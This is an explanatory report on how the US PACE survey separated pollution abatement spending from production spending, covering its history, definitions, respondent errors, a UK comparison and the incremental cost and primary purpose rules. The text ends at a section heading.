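# Separating pollution abatement spending from production spending in the US PACE survey

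## The PACE survey and the two kinds of pollution control

The Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) survey measured what US manufacturing plants spent on controlling pollution. The U.S. Census Bureau ran it almost every year from 1973 to 1994, then only for 1999 and 2005. In the survey, pollution abatement meant treating, capturing, recycling, disposing of or preventing the pollution that a plant's own production creates. Plants had to report this spending separately from what they spent on making goods, but their books had no separate entry for a growing part of it. AI developers face a similar difficulty, because some of the work that makes a model safer also makes it more capable.

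Suppose two factories each cut their sulfur dioxide emissions by 500 tons a year. The first spends $10 million on a scrubber, a device that washes the gas out of the exhaust before it leaves the chimney. The second spends $40 million to replace an aging furnace with a cleaner one. The scrubber makes nothing the factory can sell, and nobody would have bought it except to cut pollution, so its whole price is a cost of pollution control. The furnace both makes the product and avoids the pollution. If the owner would otherwise have bought a dirtier furnace for $34 million, the cleaner air cost $6 million. If the owner wanted this furnace anyway because it burns less fuel, the cleaner air cost nothing. Working out the cost of pollution control therefore requires knowing what the owner would have done otherwise, which isn't on the invoice.

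The scrubber is an end-of-pipe control, meaning equipment that deals with pollution after the plant has generated it. The furnace is a process change, meaning a change to production that reduces how much pollution the plant generates. On successive PACE forms, the second kind was called "change in production process", "production process enhancement" and "pollution prevention". By 2005, "pollution prevention" also included cleaner raw materials and better prevention of leaks and spills.

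*The Pace of PACE at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Iovanna, Maguire and McGartland, 2003) describes end-of-pipe costs as "visible". Plants often record these costs under their own ledger heading, and where they don't, the equipment is conspicuous enough that a manager filling in a form will remember it. The costs of cleaner production are "hidden" among materials and general operating expenses. *PACE Survey* (Ross, Gallaher and colleagues, 2004), a background report for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), makes much the same distinction. Standalone systems are easy to identify, while pollution prevention is often an inseparable part of a larger project with commercial aims.

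The layout of the last questionnaire, the U.S. Census Bureau's *2005 Survey of Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE)* (2006), reflects this difference. For air pollution, the questionnaire lists sixteen kinds of device, including scrubbers, flares and baghouses (large filters that trap dust). Plants entered how many of each they had running at the start of the year and how many they had added since. For prevention, there are only a few boxes to tick, such as "process/equipment modification/redesign". Modifications, unlike devices, have no natural unit for counting. The device list also includes a doubtful case, boilers that also burn off polluted air. According to the accompanying *2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) Survey Guidelines* (2006), plants install these mainly for heat or steam.

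### Who ran the survey, who answered and who used it

The Census Bureau mailed the forms, collected the answers and published totals by industry and by state. EPA funded the work from the 1999 survey onward. Individual plants filled in the forms, rather than the companies that owned them. Under the 2005 guidelines, a plant reported only for its own address, even if it shared abatement equipment or staff with a sister plant, and it left out head-office spending unless head office had billed it directly. Ross and colleagues point out that this excludes research and development paid for at the corporate level. The exclusion probably matters more for process changes than for scrubbers, since a company can buy a scrubber ready-made but may have to develop a cleaner process itself.

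Title 13 of the United States Code, which governs the census, made answering the survey compulsory and kept the answers confidential. Only people sworn to protect Census Bureau information could see a plant's report, and they could use it only for statistics. Even the copy in the plant's own files was immune from legal process. A manager could therefore report a figure without handing evidence to a regulator or a litigant. Confidentiality also meant that outsiders could not check individual answers, and researchers who wanted plant-level data had to work inside the Census Bureau's research data centers.

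According to the guidelines, the 2005 form took a plant an estimated eight hours on average. Becker and Shadbegian (2007), in *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing*, put the sample at about 20,400 of the country's more than 350,000 manufacturing plants, with those likely to spend the most sampled most heavily. The Bureau exempted about 242,000 plants with fewer than 20 employees. Becker and Shadbegian estimate that plants of that size accounted for only 3.0% of manufacturers' environmental spending in 1999.

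EPA was the largest user of the survey results. Congress and the White House required the agency to account for what environmental rules cost, and Iovanna and colleagues list reports that relied on PACE data, including a 1990 report to Congress on the cost of a clean environment and a study of the costs and benefits of air pollution control from 1970 to 1990. When EPA drafted a new rule, it could also check its engineers' cost estimates against the survey. A notice in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (2005), also lists the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which needed the capital figures for their work on investment and productivity. Academic economists used the data to study whether environmental costs influence where firms build plants, how productive firms are and how they fare in international trade.

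Most of these users wanted to know the cost of regulation, which the survey did not quite measure. Plants reported voluntary and legally required abatement together, and did not separate federal rules from state or local ones. EPA would have liked this breakdown but went without it because, in the judgment of Iovanna and colleagues, plants could not have produced it from their records.

### From an annual survey to a single year

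The annual series ran from 1973 to 1994, except for 1987, and then stopped because the Census Bureau lacked the budget. In 1998 EPA arranged with the Bureau to revive it, and in 2000 plants received a new questionnaire about their 1999 spending. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that must approve federal surveys, doubted whether plants could give meaningful answers and approved the survey for that one year only, pending a review of the responses.

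The 1999 results were of limited use, largely because the new form had changed the meaning of the main terms and the results could not be compared with those from earlier years. EPA started again in late 2003, with the research institute RTI International leading part of the work. The team tested a redesigned form at 18 volunteer plants, and the Census Bureau then mailed a pilot version to about 2,000 more. The new survey's definitions stayed close to those used in 1994. OMB approved the survey for three reference years, 2005 to 2007, and the first forms went out in April 2006.

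Only the first of those three years produced any published data. The Census Bureau announced a second round in December 2006, when the Federal Register notice *Annual Surveys in the Manufacturing Area* (2006) listed PACE among the surveys the Bureau was conducting for that year. The notice may repeat older wording, since its description of PACE still covers mines and electric utilities, which the redesign had dropped. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Pollution Abatement Costs & Expenditures Survey* page lists 2005 as the last survey year, and the archive list in the Federal Depository Library Program's *Current industrial reports. MA 200, Pollution abatement costs and expenditures* (2023) ends with the same year.

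No revival appears to be planned. On its own page,  cites limited resources and reports no efforts under way to run the survey again.

EPA's page, *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures*, has an update date of February 2025, but its text is clearly older, since it gives 2009 as the earliest possible restart. The page is therefore weak evidence of what the agency intends now. Still, neither agency's page mentions a new round, and the newest PACE figures cover spending from more than twenty years ago.

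### The growth of process change

Over the life of the annual survey, spending on process changes, which is hard to count, grew much faster than spending that was easy to count. *Estimating Pollution Abatement Costs* (Färe, Grosskopf and Pasurka, 2003) uses the first and last annual reports to show that process changes rose from 17.4% of manufacturers' capital expenditure on air pollution control in 1973 to 48.3% in 1994. That expenditure totaled $4,311 million in 1994, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures* (1996), so about $2.1 billion of it depended on plants' judgments about what part of a production investment was environmental.

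If plants had misjudged the environmental part of their process changes by 20%, the error in the total air figure would have been about 3.5% in 1973 and almost 10% in 1994. Färe and colleagues argue that operating costs also become harder to attribute to abatement as process changes take a larger share of the capital. A scrubber's chemicals are used only for abatement, but a cleaner furnace uses the same fuel and crew for both production and abatement.

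The two percentages should be treated with caution because the plants that reported them may not be able to make the distinction reliably. The Census Bureau also reworded its definitions and instructions in 1992, so part of the rise could be a change in how plants classified their projects. The direction is probably right, though. Iovanna and colleagues at EPA also saw plants moving from end-of-pipe equipment to cleaner processes. In the pilot for the redesigned survey, Becker and Shadbegian found that the share of abatement capital going to treatment and disposal had fallen further since 1994.

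### What plants reported for 2005

For 2005, manufacturers reported $5,907.8 million of capital expenditure on pollution abatement, or 4.6% of their new capital spending. This covers equipment and structures bought and installed during the year. Their operating costs, the yearly cost of running abatement, were $20,677.6 million, or 0.44% of the value of goods shipped. The two totals cannot simply be added, because operating costs include $2,848.4 million of depreciation on equipment already counted as capital expenditure in the year it was bought.

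The share of new capital spending that went to abatement varied considerably by industry. It was 15.8% for makers of petroleum and coal products and about 1% for makers of computers and electronics.

Plants also divided their spending among four activities. Treatment and capture corresponds most closely to end-of-pipe control, and prevention to process change.

| Activity | Capital expenditure ($ million) | Share of capital | Operating costs ($ million) | Share of operating costs |
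|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment/capture | 3,112.7 | 53% | 10,762.8 | 52% |
| Prevention | 2,104.2 | 36% | 3,599.4 | 17% |
| Recycling | 372.6 | 6% | 1,748.3 | 8% |
| Disposal | 318.3 | 5% | 4,567.0 | 22% |

The 48.3% share for process change in 1994 covers only air pollution, while the later 36% for prevention also covers water and solid waste. The lower figure is therefore not evidence that process change had declined.

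The gap between prevention's share of capital spending and its share of operating costs is harder to explain. Disposal accounts for some of it, since hauling waste away costs a lot every year but needs little equipment. Without disposal, however, prevention still makes up 38% of capital spending and only 22% of operating costs. The published totals fit two explanations. Cleaner processes may cost little to run, because a plant that generates less pollution has less to treat. Or plants may not have separated the running costs of these processes from their ordinary spending on fuel, wages and materials.

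Prevention spending was also concentrated in two industries, with petroleum and chemical manufacturers together reporting 63% of all prevention capital. Prevention is the hardest category to count, and its national figure therefore depends heavily on how managers in those industries judged what they would have built anyway.

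## Deciding which activities count as pollution abatement

A manager had to decide whether a new furnace belonged on the form, and under which heading, before working out how much of it was environmental spending. EPA, which developed the content of the 2005 survey, decided what counted mainly by the source of the pollution, which had to be the plant's own production. Pollution that customers caused by using the product did not count. Neither did trash from the plant's offices and cafeteria, although a plant that could not separate this trash from its industrial waste could report the whole disposal bill. The activity's main purpose also had to be pollution abatement.

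### The four activities

The 2005 guidelines divided abatement into four activities. Treatment or capture removes pollutants after production generates them, or changes their physical, chemical or biological character before release. For example, a baghouse captures pollution, and bacteria in a lagoon treat waste by breaking it down. Recycling is the processing of waste after production for reuse on site or elsewhere. Disposal is the final placement of the remaining waste, for instance in a landfill, or its destruction. Prevention reduces the amount of pollution that production generates.

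Reusing chemicals can fall under either prevention or recycling. If a plant feeds used chemicals straight back into production through a closed-cycle system, the guidelines class the system as prevention. If the chemicals leave the process as waste and the plant then reclaims them, the work counts as recycling.

The guidelines recognized three kinds of prevention:

- Changed raw materials, such as a water-based solvent in place of an oil-based one.
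- Leak and spill prevention, which covers maintenance, training and stock control as well as equipment. A plant with a leak detection program would report both its handheld vapor detectors and the wages of the staff who used them.
- Changed process or equipment, which includes new technology, new procedures and products redesigned so that making them pollutes less. A cleaner furnace belongs here.

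Plants ticked a box for each kind of prevention they had included but gave no separate dollar amounts. The published results therefore cannot show how much of the $2,104.2 million in capital spending on prevention went into redesigned processes and how much into leak detectors, which are far easier to count.

The split into four activities came from the 1999 questionnaire. Becker and Shadbegian report that data users wanted to keep it, although the 1999 form had confusingly called treatment alone "pollution abatement". *Redesign of the 2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditure Survey* (Gallaher, Morgan and Shadbegian 2008) describes interviews in which plant staff told the redesign team that they could sort capital expenditure into the four activities, but were more likely to track operating costs by wages, energy, materials and contract work. The 2005 form therefore asked for the dollar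 amount of capital expenditure on each activity, but only for each activity's percentage of total operating costs. Prevention's 17% share of operating costs is based on those percentages, which managers usually had to estimate.

### What plants had to leave out

EPA gave plants a list of exclusions but few explicit reasons for them. Most of the exclusions follow from the boundary. Worker safety spending falls outside it, for example, since a fan that draws fumes away from a workbench protects people inside the building rather than the environment outside. Worker safety and pollution abatement are easily confused because the same ducts may carry the fumes to a baghouse. Some plants told the redesign team that they removed fumes and dust mainly to protect their workers and would run their air-handling systems even without a baghouse.

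The PACE survey excluded habitat protection because it does not deal with pollutants from the plant's production. Restoring a wetland beside a factory, for example, protects the environment but does not treat, capture or prevent any of the factory's pollution.

The survey also excluded head-office costs that the plant was not billed for, even though some of them plainly paid for pollution control. Gallaher and colleagues say this was because the survey collected costs plant by plant. Plants reported billed amounts under contract work. Without a bill, a plant would have had to guess its share of the cost of a department that served the whole company.

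Gallaher and colleagues give the same explanation for excluding research and development, which companies often pay for centrally. But the guidelines also excluded costs that this explanation doesn't cover: research staff on the plant's own payroll, research equipment and research services bought from outside. A plant that invented a cleaner process in its own laboratory would therefore report what it spent on equipment for the process but not what it spent on the research.

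The broadest exclusion covered projects that raise profits or efficiency and happen to cut pollution. One example in the guidelines is new equipment that uses less electricity. It may reduce emissions at the local power station rather than at the plant that buys it, and the buyer may only want a lower bill. Another example is a raw material that pollutes less and costs less than the old one. The plant spends nothing extra, so it has no cost to report. Without this exclusion, the totals would have included much ordinary modernization, since newer equipment often wastes less fuel and material.

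A few costs close to the boundary had separate boxes, outside the main totals. One box covered payments to governments for permits and fees, and another covered site cleanup, meaning the repair of contamination from current or past production. Whether work counts as cleanup or prevention depends partly on timing. One of the 18 plants in the pretest of the new form had an underground storage tank that was not leaking. The plant replaced it with one above ground as a precaution and treated the project as prevention. If the old tank had leaked, the work on the contaminated soil would have been site cleanup.

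### Product redesign, a question without a published answer

The form also had a box for product redesign, which here meant changing a product so that its users pollute less. Removing sulfur from gasoline, for example, reduces emissions from cars but not from the refinery, so the survey did not count the spending as abatement. When a paint manufacturer reformulated a coating, the cost was product redesign if the aim was to reduce its customers' emissions, but prevention if the aim was to reduce emissions at its own plant. None of the examples in the guidelines covers a reformulation that does both.

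EPA and the Census Bureau asked about spending on product redesign mainly to keep it out of the other categories on the form. Refineries were buying costly desulfurization equipment to meet new rules on gasoline, and people from the petroleum industry asked for somewhere to report it. According to Gallaher and colleagues, the agencies expected that refineries would otherwise enter these costs elsewhere on the form. They kept the question but did not plan to tabulate the answers, so the published report has columns for permits, cleanup and cost offsets (money recovered through abatement), but none for product redesign.

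Redesign costs were large enough to justify the precaution. The only pretest plant with such costs was a refinery, which reported more than $100 million for 2004. The petroleum and coal products industry reported $1,743.0 million of abatement capital for 2005, so a single misplaced entry of that size could have raised the industry's figure by about 6%. In the larger pilot survey, 75% of petroleum refineries reported capital expenditure on product redesign.

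This solution leaves some regulatory costs out of the published data. A refiner that installed desulfurization equipment because of an environmental rule bore a cost of regulation, but the refining industry's PACE total excludes that cost, so it does not represent the industry's full environmental spending.

### Where respondents misplaced items

Some plants misclassified their spending despite clear definitions. RTI International, which ran the pretest, sent an economist and an engineer to each plant after it had returned its form. They saw very little pollution prevention under way, but some plants had assigned a large share of their operating costs to it, in most cases wrongly.

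Baghouses were a common cause of confusion between treatment and prevention. Two plants took "treatment", the category's name on the pretest form, to mean a chemical process. Since a baghouse only traps dust, they reasoned that it prevents the dust from reaching the air rather than treating it. This is a reasonable reading of the words, but it put typical end-of-pipe equipment into the category meant for cleaner production. The redesign team renamed the treatment category "treatment/capture" for 2005. If some plants still made the mistake, the published figures overstate prevention and understate treatment.

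Plants also confused disposal with recycling. Steelmakers, for example, may pay a contractor to take away baghouse dust. Someone later recovers metal from the dust, and the rest goes to a landfill. The steelmaker usually receives no money for the metal, only a lower disposal fee. One plant insisted that it disposed of nothing because all its waste went off-site for recycling. The redesign team regarded payments to these contractors as disposal spending and concluded that these plants had overstated their recycling.

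Both mistakes moved spending between categories without changing a plant's total. They therefore have little effect on estimates of the overall cost of abatement but greatly affect comparisons between end-of-pipe control and prevention.

Permits caused a different kind of error, in which plants left out costs or added ones that did not belong. One plant omitted its air permits because it said it was paying for the right to release pollution, not abating it. The argument has some logic, but the form had a separate box for these payments. Another plant wrongly included $200,000 in water discharge fees, although the water was clean and the discharge was a normal part of manufacturing. Several plants did not know where to put the wages of staff who prepared permit applications, which belonged with operating costs rather than permit fees.

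The team responded to most of these problems by adding examples to the guidelines. The pretest form had also asked what percentage of spending dealt with hazardous pollutants. Some managers admitted that their answers were guesses, and the team dropped the question from the 2005 form.

### The pretest quiz

The pretest form also included a short quiz describing three projects. For each one, respondents chose whether to count the cost as treatment, count it as prevention, or leave it out of the survey. They answered correctly 88% of the time overall.

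| Project in the quiz | Correct answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| New flotation clarifier, a device for cleaning wastewater | Treatment | 92% |
| Boilers refitted to burn a cleaner, slightly dearer fuel under a new regulation | Prevention | 88% |
| Waste-capture unit bought mainly to increase profits | Leave out | 82% |

The last project was a $10,000 unit that captured hazardous waste, lasted ten years and cost almost nothing to run. The plant could recycle the waste and earn $5,000 a year from it, so the unit would pay for itself in two years and gain the plant $40,000 over its life, before interest. An owner who cared nothing about pollution would still buy it, so the correct entry for abatement capital was zero. The $5,000 a year did not count as a cost offset either, because offsets had to come from activities done for the environment.

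A respondent who got this wrong would have reported $10,000 as a cost of protecting the environment when the plant had made money. Now suppose that the same unit recovered the same waste, but the waste brought in only $500 a year. The unit would earn back half its price in ten years, so the plant could not have bought it for profit. If the plant bought it to control pollution, the full $10,000 would belong on the form, with the $500 a year entered separately as a cost offset.

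A score of 82% means that roughly three of the 18 plants chose the wrong answer. The sample was small, and the question was easier than the real task because it stated that the main purpose was to increase profitability. Respondents did not have to work out the motive, but at their own plants they often had to infer it because corporate headquarters typically made the investment decisions. The quiz therefore shows that most respondents understood the rule, but not that they could apply it to their own equipment. About a third of the respondents had completed an earlier PACE survey, and they had much less trouble with the definitions.

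### Where the UK and EU draw the line

The UK runs a similar survey but draws some of the boundaries differently. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) started it with a pilot for 1994. Hatley (2014), in *Environmental Protection Expenditure by Industry*, gives the survey's definition, which came from the European Union's statistical office. Like PACE, it covers activities whose main purpose is to deal with pollution, but it also covers "any other degradation of the environment" that a company causes, which brings in the protection of species and landscapes.

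Defra's *Government Survey of Environmental Protection Expenditure by Industry* questionnaire for 2013 defines end-of-pipe equipment as equipment that treats, handles, measures or disposes of emissions and waste but takes no part in production. Integrated expenditure, the UK term for process change, covers new or modified production facilities with environmental protection designed into them.

| | PACE survey, 2005 | UK survey, 2013 |
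|---|---|---|
| End-of-pipe equipment | Full cost | Full cost |
| New cleaner process | Extra cost only | Total cost, then the extra cost |
| Research and development | Excluded | Separate question |
| Nature protection | Excluded | Included |
| Worker health and safety | Excluded | Excluded |
| Reporting unit | One plant | A site, a division or a whole company |

When a survey asks for both the total and the extra cost, a checker can question a company that enters the same figure for both, since it may have counted the whole price of a production line as environmental spending. The PACE form asked only for the extra cost, so this mistake would be harder to spot.

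Defra also gave companies a decision tree for doubtful cases. If the equipment's main function was to treat or prevent pollution, the company reported the full cost. If it had several functions and environmental aims played some part in the purchase, the company reported the cost of any distinct part that accounted for the environmental improvement. If it could not identify such a part, but would otherwise have chosen something cheaper, it reported the difference in cost. If none of these steps produced a figure, it reported nothing, because "we have to assume that economic sense is the predominant purpose". EPA instead told plants to estimate the environmental portion when their records did not show it. For a furnace bought for mixed and unclear reasons, a UK company could therefore report nothing while a US plant reported a manager's estimate.

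The UK results give some idea of how much the PACE exclusions might matter. Hatley puts research and development at £145 million in 2012, or 6% of all environmental protection spending by the industries surveyed, and nature protection at 14% of operating expenditure. These figures are rough, since only 227 of the 1,097 companies sampled returned usable answers, and the uncertainty range for research and development is £15 million to £274 million.

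The split between the two kinds of equipment was even less stable. Hatley's figures imply that integrated processes made up about 30% of environmental capital expenditure in 2009, 80% in 2010, 20% in 2011 and 70% in 2012. These swings reflect small samples that changed between surveys, rather than companies reversing their approach to pollution every year. Hatley notes that one company's large investment could shift the estimate for a whole industry.

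The UK still asks these questions. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) took over the survey in 2016 and now sends it to about 3,000 businesses. It paused the survey in 2024 and so has no data for 2023, but ONS's *Environmental Protection Expenditure Survey, UK* (2026) provides estimates for 2024. Since ONS took over, integrated investment has almost vanished from the results. ONS reports that end-of-pipe equipment accounted for 94.4% of environmental capital expenditure in 2021 and nearly all of the £0.4 billion spent in 2022. The survey's questions, wording and sample all changed with the move to ONS, so these figures are not good evidence that British industry has stopped investing in cleaner processes.

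Part of the imbalance comes from the counting rule. ONS's *Environmental Protection Expenditure (EPE) Survey QMI* (2026), a report on the survey's quality and methods, explains that the estimates include the whole cost of separate equipment but only the additional cost of integrated equipment. Industries that make their production processes cleaner are therefore likely to show lower spending than industries that treat pollution afterward. PACE used the same rule, so the factory with the $10 million scrubber would have reported more than the one with the $40 million furnace.

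## Splitting the cost of equipment that both produces and abates

A manager who counted a cleaner furnace as pollution prevention still had to work out how much of its cost to report. The survey's designers relied on two rules. Under the incremental cost rule, a plant reported only the amount it spent beyond what it would have spent without the environmental aim. Under the primary purpose rule, it counted a project only if protecting the environment was the main reason for it. The two rules can give very different figures for the same machine, and the instructions combined them differently in 1992, 1999 and 2005.

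### The incremental cost rule

The incremental cost rule is a subtraction:

incremental cost = actual spending − baseline spending

Actual spending is what the plant paid for the equipment it bought. Baseline spending is the cost of the equipment or process it would have chosen without the environmental aim. The baseline is $34 million for the $40 million furnace and usually zero for a scrubber, since the alternative is to buy nothing.

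Becker and Shadbegian report in *A Change of PACE* (2004) that, from the survey's earliest days, plants had to subtract from their actual spending "what you would have spent without the pollution abatement features built-in". The wording is slightly different in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures, 1983* (1985), where the comparison is with "comparable plant and equipment without pollution abatement features".

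To use the formula, a respondent has to know which machine the plant would otherwise have bought and what it would have cost, including installation, in the same year and at the same capacity. The respondent also has to know why the plant paid the difference, because only the money spent to reduce emissions belongs on the form.

After telephoning and interviewing respondents, the U.S. Census Bureau warned users of the 1983 data that plants often found the difference very difficult to estimate. It did not know whether the resulting errors made the totals too high or too low, and it advised users to treat the process change figures with care.

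The wording also allowed more than one baseline. The 1983 instructions pointed to a similar new machine without the cleaner features. The guidelines for the 2004 pretest, which Gallaher and colleagues reproduce, used what the plant would have spent "in the absence of environmental concerns". These baselines differ when an environmental rule changes the date of an investment as well as its design.

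Suppose the owner of an old furnace could have run it for another five years, but a new emission limit forces a replacement now. The new furnace still costs $6 million more than a similar one without the cleaner features. Without environmental concerns, however, the owner would not have bought a furnace this year, so the extra spending for the year is the full $40 million. The burden on the owner is between these two figures, at about $16 million. This is the $6 million plus the cost of spending the other $34 million five years early, assuming 7% interest and leaving aside running costs and later replacements. A survey that covers one year at a time cannot record this burden.

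### When no baseline machine is left to price

Becker and Shadbegian presume that the subtraction became harder over the years, as production equipment without abatement features became rarer. They offer no data on this, but an invented example illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a manufacturer sells a clean kiln for $5 million and a conventional one for $4.4 million. A plant that buys the clean kiln can work out the $0.6 million difference from the price list. Some years later, the manufacturer stops making the conventional kiln and sells only the clean one, for $5.5 million. A plant that buys it then has no current conventional price to subtract.

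A respondent who buys that model could adjust the conventional kiln's last price for inflation. This works for a year or two, but general inflation is a poor guide to what a discontinued machine would cost with today's materials and controls. The respondent could also ask the manufacturer how much the cleaner features add to the price. The manufacturer may not know, because its engineers designed the burners, controls and casing together and there is no part they could leave out.

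The remaining option is to report zero. This is defensible for a single plant, since a buyer who cared nothing about pollution would also have to pay $5.5 million, but it can badly understate the cost to the industry. If the cleaner features still add $0.6 million to the cost of each kiln, and plants buy 100 kilns a year, they spend $60 million a year on cleaner air and report none of it. The measured cost of the regulation therefore falls to zero once every kiln on the market has these features.

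Zero is sometimes the correct abatement cost for the industry too. A cleaner design may have become standard because it is cheaper to build or run, in which case nobody is paying extra for clean air. The respondent cannot tell this case from one in which the industry does pay extra, because in both there is only one machine to buy, at one price.

In Becker and Shadbegian's totals for 1994, process changes for air, water and solid waste came to $3,130.1 million, or 41% of manufacturers' abatement capital. Some of that spending needed no baseline, because the process change category on the 1994 form also included recycling and monitoring equipment, much of which is separate from production and has its own price. The rest was machinery whose price the plant had to divide between production and abatement.

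### The 1992 fallback

In 1992 the Bureau added instructions for plants that could not separate the abatement part of a process change from the parts that served efficiency, energy saving or worker safety. If the project's main purpose was environmental protection, the plant had to report the entire cost and say so in the remarks section; otherwise it reported none of it.

The Bureau cautioned plants not to report any part of a project whose main purpose was to improve efficiency, even if the project included abatement features that the law required. Becker and Shadbegian do not endorse this approach, but they credit the instructions with being relatively explicit.

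In the survey for 1983, the Bureau had already classified devices that removed more than one pollutant by their primary purpose, but it used this only to choose which pollutant's column the spending went into. From 1992, primary purpose could also determine whether the spending was counted.

The fallback was practical because plants were more likely to have a record of a project's purpose than of a machine they had not bought. Gallaher and colleagues found that company accounts often gave each capital project a code, such as environmental, process maintenance or quality improvement, which a manager could use to fill in the form. But a project coded as quality improvement counted as no abatement spending, no matter how much of it served to reduce pollution. Projects coded as environmental could also include unrelated costs, because plants sometimes did other maintenance while equipment was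 shut down for an environmental project and had trouble separating the costs.

There is no particular reason to expect the projects reported in full to make up for those left out. Suppose companies carry out ten projects of $20 million each, $3 million of each is environmental, and no plant can make the split. The correct total is $30 million, but plants would report $20 million if one project had a mainly environmental purpose and $40 million if two did.

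More generally, let C be the total cost of such projects, s the share of that cost that is truly environmental, and p the share spent on projects whose main purpose is environmental. Plants should report sC, but under the fallback they report pC, so the error in the total is (p − s)C. This error is zero only if p equals s, which is 15% in this example. Even then, every plant's figure would be wrong, because each would have reported $0 or $20 million instead of $3 million, which matters to economists who study the survey plant by plant.

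The caution about legal requirements kept some legally required spending out of the figures, though most users wanted to know what regulation cost. It also made a plant's answer depend on its records. Two plants might install the same line under the same law, mainly to raise output. A plant that could price the required features would report them under the ordinary incremental cost rule, while a plant that could not would report nothing. Both answers went on the same line of the form as the whole-project figures, so the published totals do not show how much of the reported spending was calculated by subtraction and how much came from the fallback.

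### The wording of 1999 and 2005

The 1999 instruction booklet had no separate section on splitting costs. The closest thing to a rule was a passage, under the definition of pollution prevention, about "integrated" processes, which combine production and prevention. Spending on such a process counted only if the plant selected it primarily for environmental protection, meaning that "an alternative production process would have been chosen absent this consideration".

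The passage treats two tests as one. The first is whether the plant would have chosen different equipment without the environmental requirement, and the second is whether abatement was the main reason for the purchase. A plant might need more capacity and be set to buy a new line in any case, but pick the cleaner of two models because of an emission limit. The line passes the first test, because without the limit the plant would have chosen the other model. But a respondent could just as reasonably answer that the plant selected the line primarily to make more goods, in which case it fails the second.

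The passage also does not specify whether a plant should report the whole cost of a qualifying process or only the extra cost. Becker and Shadbegian conclude that the wording did not necessarily conflict with the older rule but allowed other interpretations. Plants that were unsure could also tick a box to indicate that the information was not available. Reported prevention spending was much lower for 1999 than for 1994, and the vaguer wording is only one possible reason.

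Becker and Shadbegian urged the designers of any future survey to explain, with examples, how plants should report equipment that serves both production and abatement. Gallaher and colleagues report that during the redesign that followed, plants told the team they were confused about projects with both environmental and other aims, such as routine equipment upgrades that save energy and therefore cause less pollution.

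In the 2005 instructions, EPA brought back the subtraction and kept the primary purpose rule. On the form, it told plants to include only the incremental cost of upgrades whose primary purpose was pollution abatement. In the separate guidelines, it added an exception for investments with another primary purpose. Plants were to report any portion of such an investment that they could specifically identify as pollution abatement.

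For a project that was mainly environmental, the plant reported the extra cost over the baseline, estimating it if the records did not show it. For a project that was mainly about production, the plant reported only the part it could identify as abatement, if any. The main change from 1992 was that plants had to estimate a portion of the environmental projects they could not split, which they had previously reported in full. A respondent who read the form but not the guidelines would have missed the exception for identifiable abatement and left out those parts of production projects.

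One of EPA's examples does not fit this procedure. The 2004 pretest guidelines described a plant that installs a new technology which emits less per ton of product than the conventional one but needs slightly more electricity and labor. In the example, the plant should report the cost of buying and installing the technology as abatement capital, and should report the difference from the conventional technology only for operating costs. The example makes no deduction for the conventional equipment that the plant would otherwise have bought, although the same guidelines called for incremental capital expenditure.

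EPA kept the example in the 2005 guidelines, adding only that the technology's primary purpose was to reduce emissions. A manager who had bought the $40 million furnace mainly for cleaner air could enter $6 million by following the general instruction or $40 million by following the example. If many plants followed the example, this would help explain why prevention made up 36% of abatement capital in 2005 but only 17% of operating costs, because the capital figures would include the full cost of machines while the operating figures would mostly include only the extra cost of preventing pollution. Nobody has established how many plants read the instructions this way.

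### The official dryer example

The 2005 guidelines contain one worked calculation of incremental capital expenditure. A plant upgrades a rotary dryer, a heated drum that dries material in a stream of air. At the dryer's exhaust it installs three pieces of equipment for $8.0 million:

| Equipment | Cost ($ million) | Why the plant needs it | Amount to report ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiclone, which spins solid material out of the air | 1.8 | To recover the dried product | 0 |
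| Electrostatic precipitator, which removes fine dust with an electric charge | 5.2 | To meet air emission standards | 5.2 |
| Emissions stack | 1.0 | To meet air emission standards | 1.0 |
| Total | 8.0 | | 6.2 |

The multiclone keeps dust out of the air, but the plant would need it even without environmental rules, because its product would otherwise blow away. Its cost therefore counts as production spending. The plant reports the remaining $6.2 million as treatment or capture. The formula also gives $6.2 million, which is actual spending of $8.0 million minus baseline spending of $1.8 million.

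The example clearly shows how to sort the parts of a project, but not how to divide the price of one part, which is much harder. Each piece of equipment has its own price and counts entirely as production or abatement, so the manager never has to estimate what a different dryer would have cost.

Even this baseline is a little too simple, because a plant with no environmental aim would probably still have paid for a basic vent to let hot exhaust out of the building. If that vent had cost $0.2 million, subtracting it would leave $6.0 million. The difference is small, and few managers would have thought to look for it.

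### An invented production line

The cost of a cleaner production line is harder to split, because its parts cannot be sorted into production and abatement equipment. Suppose a plant buys such a line for $20 million, and a conventional line with the same capacity costs $17 million. The amount the plant reports as abatement spending depends on the survey's instructions and, under some of them, on why the company bought the line.

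| Instructions | Bought mainly for cleaner air | Bought mainly for more output, with the cleaner version chosen to meet an emission limit |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost rule, baseline known | $3 million | $3 million |
| 1992 fallback, split not possible | $20 million | $0 |
| 1999 wording | $3 million or $20 million | $0 if the plant reads "primarily" strictly |
| 2005 general instructions | $3 million | $3 million if the plant can identify the cleaner features, otherwise $0 |
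| 2005 example of a new technology | $20 million | Does not apply |

The right-hand column is probably the more common situation, since companies seldom buy an entire production line to reduce air pollution. In that column, the company bought a line because it needed more output, and it paid $3 million more for this one because of the emission limit. The incremental cost rule applies to the extra $3 million, but the primary purpose rule applies to the purchase as a whole, so the reason for the extra spending doesn't affect how that rule classifies it.

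Under the primary purpose rule, the amount a plant reports for the same equipment also depends on what the company calls a project. If its budget lists the line and the cleaner features together, the project is mainly about output and the plant reports no abatement spending. If the budget lists the features as a separate $3 million project, that project is mainly environmental and the plant reports $3 million.

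When the cleaner version saves money, the amount reported under the incremental cost rule can depend on the return a company requires. Suppose the extra $3 million also saves $400,000 a year in fuel for 15 years. A company that requires a 10% return values those savings at $3.04 million today. It would have chosen the cleaner line for profit alone, so its baseline is the cleaner line and it reports zero. A company that requires 12% values the same savings at $2.72 million. It would not have bought the cleaner line without the environmental aim, so it reports the full $3 million and enters the fuel savings separately as a cost offset.

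After savings, cleaner air cost the company with the 12% required return only about $0.28 million. A small difference in required returns changed the capital figure from zero to $3 million, and using that figure without the offsets would greatly overstate the cost.

### Motives that plants did not know
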